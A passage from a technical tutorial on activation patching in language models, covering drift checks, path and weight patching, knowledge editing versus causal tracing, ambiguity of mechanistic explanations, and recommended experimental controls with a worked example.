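On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal and cancel. The host has (1, 1, 1, 1) and $y = 1$, while the donor has (3, 3, −1, −1) and $y = -1$. Replacing only the host's $h_2$ with the donor's gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, the donor's output, although the information normally comes from $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models. But partial cancellation does occur, for example when later MLP neurons erase part of a head's output.

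Patching both modules together would have shown the mistake, because the output would have stayed at 1. Only patching a complete boundary rules out all mismatches of this kind.

### Mixed memories

The same problem arises on a larger scale in a hybrid model, which stores context in both a key-value cache and a recurrent state. The model normally computes both from the same text, and each layer's entries depend on what other layers added to the residual stream. The recurrent state is normally zero only at the start of a text, when the cache is also empty. Resetting the state while keeping several hundred cached tokens therefore creates a combination that never occurs in normal use.

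Emptying the cache is no less disruptive. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the attention that would have gone to the context goes to the few tokens of the query instead. The attention layers may then add large, irrelevant vectors to the residual stream.

Afendulev and colleagues' state-swap experiment keeps the model closer to normal operation because each memory has an ordinary size and content, although the two contain conflicting language instructions. Removing a memory is more likely to disrupt the model as a whole, which may be why Falcon-H1-7B accepted most unrelated words in the recognition test when it had only its cache.

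An experimenter can separate missing information from incoherence by replacing the state with one from a neutral context of similar length and format, instead of resetting it. If the model fails in the same way, missing information is the more likely explanation. Another control swaps memories between two contexts that give the same facts and instructions in different words. Any drop in performance after this swap comes from the mismatch itself.

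### Checking for drift

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives an example of such checks. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Corrupting the answer by replacing its token embeddings with averages made the reported confidence collapse. The study then restored the clean stream at one position in layer 25.

| | Newline after the answer | Next token |
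|---|---|---|
| Recovery of confidence | 24.3% | −1.4% |
| Cosine similarity, clean and corrupted | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Norm ratio | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Natural range of cosine | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Natural range of norm ratio | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.11 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. The norm ratio compares their lengths. The natural ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile over pairs of ordinary activations, taken from 3,000 questions. The patch made a similarly small change at both positions but affected confidence only at the newline, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to change confidence.

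These percentiles also make a reasonable threshold. Since 10% of natural pairs fall outside the range, a patch has drifted if clearly more than 10% of its activations do. When the study added a confidence direction to the stream at the stronger of its two main settings, the cosine fell to between 0.992 and 0.995, below the natural range at both positions. The study nevertheless describes all its interventions as well within that range.

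Raw cosine similarity can miss an unnatural patch because activations at the same position share a large constant part. Suppose that part has length 30 and the part specific to each question has length 1, at right angles to the constant part and to the specific parts of other questions. The activations for two questions then have a cosine of 0.9989. Replacing an activation with the mean deletes everything specific to the question, yet the mean has a cosine of 0.9994 with the original, higher than that between two real activations. Subtracting the mean from every activation before comparing them reveals the deletion, because the replacement then has length zero.

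When a patch swaps a whole vector, measuring the inputs to later modules is more informative than measuring the vector itself. The model produced the replacement vector in an ordinary run, so anything unusual comes from combining it with the run being patched, and this appears in the later inputs. One can compare those inputs with the ones in unpatched runs, using the same percentiles.

Controls on the output cover some of what these distances miss:

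- **Same-value donors.** Take the activation from a different prompt with the same value of the variable under test. The study gave high-confidence questions the newline activation from other high-confidence questions, and compared this with activations from low-confidence ones. Only the low-confidence donors shifted confidence beyond the general disruption. For the recall task, the donor could be a prompt with a different dictionary that also asks about mango.
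- **Matched positions.** Apply a patch of similar size at a neighbouring token. This is a weaker control, because later tokens may ignore that position altogether, so even a damaging patch there would have no effect.
- **The leftover test.** Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural activations nearest to the patched one and fitting a flat surface through them. The part of the patched activation that lies off the surface is the divergence. Adding this part to other natural activations should not change the output by more than a chosen tolerance. A pass covers only the activations and contexts tested, so a dormant change could still appear elsewhere.

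## From a patching result to a claim about where a computation happens

A patch can change the answer nearly every time while keeping the model in ordinary states, and still not show where the model computed the answer. For example, restoring the output of layers 0 to 2 in Qwen3.5-9B brought back the original answer "red", but those layers had only preserved the word's identity. There are several separate claims between "this patch changed the output" and "the model computes this here", and a researcher can easily establish one but state another.

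### Four claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The port contains the information | A simple classifier predicts it from the activation on new prompts | The classifier relies on something that merely correlates with the information |
| The model uses it | Changing only this information at the port changes the output | The patch disturbs the model or activates a dormant pathway |
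| The module before the port computed it | The module's inputs lack the result, and the module produces it from the right inputs | The module passes on a result from an earlier layer |
| The module has a stable role | The patch has the same kind of effect with other words, templates and tasks | The patch carries over the donor's whole context |

A model can contain information at a module boundary without using it there. For example, Liang and Pan could decode an intermediate result even at the last latent positions, which had little effect on the answer. If patching in an activation redirects the output, that is evidence that the information is both present and used there, since an activation can't redirect the output with information it lacks. If the patch fails, that is only weak evidence against either, because another copy of the original information elsewhere in the model may have preserved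 the answer.

To show that a module computed something, the experimenter has to examine its inputs as well as its output. If a module adds 34 and 52, both numbers should be present at its input, but 86 should be present only at its output. Patching in the donor's inputs should then make the module output the donor's sum. Replacing the module with a linear map, as Zeng and colleagues did with layers 0 to 2, can show that it only passes information on.

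The port also limits how precise the claim can be, as Arora and colleagues found when both steps of Mamba's recall turned out to happen inside one block.

### Heads that pass three tests and fail the fourth

Researchers often assign an attention head a role when removing it damages a task, the task can be decoded from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether the activation of such a head can also carry the requested operation into another prompt. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

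1. **Removal.** Quirke set each head's output to zero and looked for heads that damaged one type of prompt much more than the others. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, the top five heads were clearly selective.
2. **Decoding.** A simple classifier identified the type of prompt from the outputs of the top five heads with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.
3. **Repair.** After removing a head, Quirke restored its clean activation in the same prompt, either at the prompt tokens or at the answer tokens.
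4. **Transfer.** Quirke copied the activation from a prompt asking for one operation into a matched prompt asking for another. Success required a change in the ranking of the answers, and a larger effect than the control donors had.

In eight representative cases (six single heads and two sets of five), restoring the prompt tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage, but none of the eight transferred the operation.

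The clock-time prompts in Qwen show why control donors matter. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of prompt. For the leading head, restoring the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The first increase is therefore not evidence of partial transfer of the operation. The patch carried over general features of the donor prompt that made the addition answer more likely whichever operation the donor asked for.

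These results show that necessity, decodability and repair are not enough to infer a reusable operation, but they don't show that the models lack one. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational prompt type, with 25 items per type. It tested heads but not MLPs. Two of the eight cases were first-layer heads, which work directly from the embeddings. These heads may mainly keep tokens recognisable for later layers, so in those two cases there may have been no operation to transfer.

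The test may also have been unable to detect a transferable operation in these heads. As a positive control, Quirke used a function vector, an average activation from worked examples that can make a model perform the task they demonstrate. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, adding the same vector never worked. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar patch overrode an explicit instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. But only one of three training runs had developed a state suitable for this test.

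### A case where transfer partly works

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* had more success with heads that represent an abstract rule. Its prompts contain three-token patterns of arbitrary words, in which the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The study copied the outputs of "symbolic induction" heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt with the same rule.

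In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words, so the heads carried the rule and not particular words. Donor prompts with different words kept 69% of the effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen3-4B, so the heads in those models seem to carry some information about the words too.

A harder test used a prompt with no examples, which gives no hint of the rule. Gemma completed it according to ABA 1% of the time. Patching in the activations of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA prompt raised this to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%. When the activations came from a prompt that followed ABB, Gemma usually gave the ABB completion instead.

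This may not conflict with Quirke's results. The host prompts here either followed the donor's rule or specified none, whereas Quirke's hosts specified a different operation. Overriding a specified operation is probably harder than supplying a missing one. The transplant of layers 16 to 18 in Qwen3.5-9B did override the key specified in the prompt, but that patch replaced the outputs of three whole mixers.

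### Path patching: from a port to a route

A patch at a port can affect everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later module responds to the change. Path patching restricts the change to the link from a sender module to a receiver module. In the recall task, the sender could be the mixers of layers 16 to 18, and the receiver could be the attention mixer of layer 19.

1. Run the donor and the host, and save the sender's output $s$ in both.
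2. Take the receiver's input from the host run and exchange only the sender's contribution: $\tilde{x} = x^{\text{host}} + s^{\text{donor}} - s^{\text{host}}$. All modules between the two keep their host outputs.
3. Let the receiver compute its output from $\tilde{x}$, and save the result.
4. Run the host again, replace only the receiver's output with the saved one, and let the later modules recompute.

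Any change in the answer must have passed directly from the sender to the receiver. If the receiver is an attention mixer, the experimenter can give the altered input to just its queries, keys or values. If changing only the query at the last position turns "wood" into "steel", the sender controls what layer 19 looks up. The four-point test does not test this route.

A small effect does not rule out an indirect connection. The channel mixers in layers 16 to 18 may transform the sender's output before layer 19 receives it, but the procedure above holds them fixed and so misses this route. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) let the MLPs recompute instead, so their paths between two heads include any MLP in between.

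At a single token position, the 64 mixers of Qwen3.5-9B have 2,080 direct links to one another and to the output. There are $2^{63}$ possible routes from the first mixer to the output, which is too many to test. Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the output, finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that most affected those, and so on.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the attention heads that matter for two tasks in GPT-2 medium: completing the sentence about John and Mary, and giving the colour of an object in a short list. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 were the same. This is good evidence that some heads have a role beyond one task, though the overlap depends on the cutoff for importance, and the paper reports having no exact way to measure it.

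The same study shows that a shared head can have different effects in different tasks. In the names task, inhibition heads steered later heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, they were active but spread their signal over all the colours, and patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Adjusting four heads to behave more as they did in the names task raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Anyone claiming that a head has a stable role should therefore specify whether its operation or its contribution to the answer is stable.

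### Weight patching: which parameters changed

Activation patching finds where a signal has an effect during a run, but the module there may only collect or amplify a signal that other modules produced. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) looked for the signal's source by copying parameters instead of activations.

They used pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They gave both the same prompt, for example one that requires an answer in capital letters, and copied the weights of one component $c$ from the trained model into the base model. The score is a recovery:

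$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from trained}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer and position matches a direction for the instruction. That direction is the stream with the instruction minus the stream without it.

In Llama-3.2-3B, on the capital-letters task, activation patching between the two models identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching identified MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, and restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the instruction signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

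They also traced the components that likely supply input to the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average over six tasks, 35% of the neurons traced for a head were also in the set that weight patching had found, and for the best-matching head the figure was 54%. The two methods therefore seem to find connected stages of one process.

The contrast between heads and neurons may be partly an artefact of the patching method. The patch copied all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of a head, because several heads can share key and value weights. A head whose new behaviour depends on its value weights would therefore score too low.

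Weight patching also locates only what training changed. If the base model already had part of the capability, the parameters responsible for that part are the same or similar in both models and score close to zero. The method also needs a usable direction, which Sun and colleagues found for only six tasks of the IFEval benchmark. Testing every neuron exactly took 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute, but in the larger model only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those in the exact ranking.

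### Locating a fact and editing it

One way to try to confirm a location is to change the model there. Meng and colleagues did this with ROME, which changes the weights of one middle MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. The edits worked well, which seemed to support the idea that the MLP stored the fact.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at nine layers. Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

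ROME's edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little, because other editing methods and other measures of success gave similar results. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, the variant closest to causal tracing. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

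They interpret tracing and editing as testing different things. Tracing measures what a module's ordinary output contributes. An edit adds a new contribution, which can work at any layer where later modules can still use it, even if that layer never stored the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* argued in 2025 that judging a location by editing requires the best possible edit there. By the same logic, the experimenter also needs to know how well the best edits at other locations work.

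*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example which suggests that an edit can override a fact instead of rewriting it. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", "South" becomes the top candidate at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 that changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top candidate at layer 24. The traced layer also depended on the wording. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are a few hand-picked cases, but they make it doubtful that tracing a single prompt finds *the* layer of a fact.

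Work from 2026 mostly still uses tracing as a rough guide. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last subject token. The best layers for the two only partly overlapped, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

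*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best editing layer, and estimates that layer from gradients. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing layers by tracing did slightly better on several measures than always editing the last three layers. On a test of finer generalisation, for instance, tracing scored 75.0, editing the last three layers scored 70.9, and choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3.

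Tracing may be more useful when different kinds of knowledge peak in different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that formulas and descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and instances of the rule in layers 13 to 15. It therefore edits the two groups of layers separately. To attribute any improvement to the tracing, one would have to compare these edits with the same edits on other pairs of layer groups.

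### Several explanations for one network

Sometimes two explanations fit the same patching results only because the prompts never separate them. For example, prompts don't separate key from position when the donor and host share a dictionary. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether explanations remain ambiguous even when the experimenter can test everything.

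A tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true), contained 85 circuits, counting every part of the network that computes XOR by itself. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

They also tried the reverse approach, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. In larger networks with up to five units per layer, the median number of explanations rose to 910,000 with the first approach and 3,700 with the reverse approach.

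The counts probably exaggerate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if one only has a harmless extra connection. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms both matched perfectly. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so large models trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may not represent language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

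They suggest that a researcher who only wants to predict or control the model can accept several explanations that work equally well, but that anyone who wants a single explanation needs stricter criteria, such as accounting for the components it leaves out.

### Maps that do the computing

The ambiguity gets worse when the experimenter can choose how to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Suppose a layer only copies two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and later layers check whether they are equal. Someone who believes this layer already computes equality could translate its state $(a, b)$ into $(e, a)$, where $e$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise.

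The translation loses no information, because $e$ and $a$ determine $b$. Suppose a host has state (1, 0), which translates to (0, 1). Patching in $e = 1$ from a donor and translating back gives (1, 1), and the later layers classify the inputs as equal. Every such patch succeeds, even though the translation computed the equality.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If each layer preserves all information about the input and can produce every output, and a few other conditions hold, then for any network and any algorithm for the task it solves, there is an invertible map that matches the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models for the names task. The maps reached almost perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

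The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which could not compute the equality above. As Pythia-410M trained, the success of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own ability. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, to linear ones that cannot amplify their input. But linear maps miss information that the model represents nonlinearly, and they can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the experimenter had in mind.

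Philosophers call this a triviality problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that requiring the relevant parts of the system to be "natural" could exclude contrived cases.

Testing on new inputs is the more practical safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new prompts.

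This objection does not apply directly to swapping a whole port vector, because the swap involves no fitted map. A weaker form of it applies when the experimenter searches many layers, positions and groups and reports the best one.

### The controls, in order

1. **Donors with the same rule but other tokens.** These separate the operation from the answer and from particular words. Add same-value donors, which here share the host's operation but differ in everything else.
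2. **Random components in equal number.** Match them for depth and type. If the chosen group beats all of $n$ random groups, the probability of this happening by chance is $1/(n+1)$, so reaching 5% takes at least 19 groups. Merullo and colleagues blocked three heads from attending to the question in the colour task, which reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, while random heads left it at 49.9%.
3. **Held-out prompts.** Choose the component on one set of prompts and report its effect on another, with new words and new templates. If none of 32 mixers has any effect and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best one will still appear to have an effect of about 6 points.
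4. **Both patching directions.** Denoise and noise, add removal if the two prompts are symmetric, and report both numbers if the directions disagree.
5. **Intervals.** Count prompts and not tokens, and treat prompts from one template as related. A result of zero needs an interval too. When Quirke tried to change the operation inside a longer calculation, the patch succeeded in 0 of 32 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.9%.

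Drift checks belong alongside all five.

### Judging a result

Suppose a team claims that the attention mixer in layer 15 of a 32-layer hybrid "compares people's ages". The team uses prompts like "Ana is 34 and Ben is 29. The younger one is", with "older" in place of "younger" in the donor prompt, and patches the mixer's output at the last position. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Result out of 100 |
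|---|---|
| Donor with the same people | 78 hosts give the donor's answer (69–86) |
| Donor with other people and ages | 71 hosts name their own older person (61–80) |
| Donor with other people, but also asking for the younger | 3 answers change (1–9) |
| Same-people donor, each of the other 31 mixers | At most 6 answers change (2–13) |
| Donor with other people, new sentence templates | 64 hosts name their own older person (54–73) |
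| Same-people donor, stream just before layer 15 | 4 answers change (1–10) |
| Removing the mixer's output | Correct answers fall from 97 to 91 |

The second row contradicts the claim. If the vector carried the result of a comparison, the host should output the name of the donor's older person, or at least favour it. Instead, it outputs the name of the older of its own two people, so the vector specifies which person to look for (the older one).

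The patched activation could still encode "the first person mentioned" if the older person always comes first. The team should split the 71 successes by order. If 36 come from 50 pairs in which donor and host list the older person in the same position, and 35 from 50 pairs in which they don't, position doesn't explain the successes.

The other rows support a narrower claim. The effect is specific to this mixer and persists on new templates with a modest loss, while inserting a foreign activation by itself changes little. The stream patch suggests that the information reaches the last position mainly through this layer. But layer 15 did not compute that information, because the word "older" was already in the prompt.

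It remains unclear whether the layer is necessary. Suppose the removal made seven correct answers wrong and one wrong answer right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have a 7% probability, so the drop from 97 to 91 is weak evidence that the layer is necessary. Other layers may also bring the word forward.

The team could defend the claim that, in English prompts comparing two ages, the layer 15 mixer brings the requested direction of comparison to the last position, and that transplanting its output redirects most answers. To find where the model compares the ages, they need prompts that differ only in the ages, and a path patch from layer 15 to the queries of the later attention layers.
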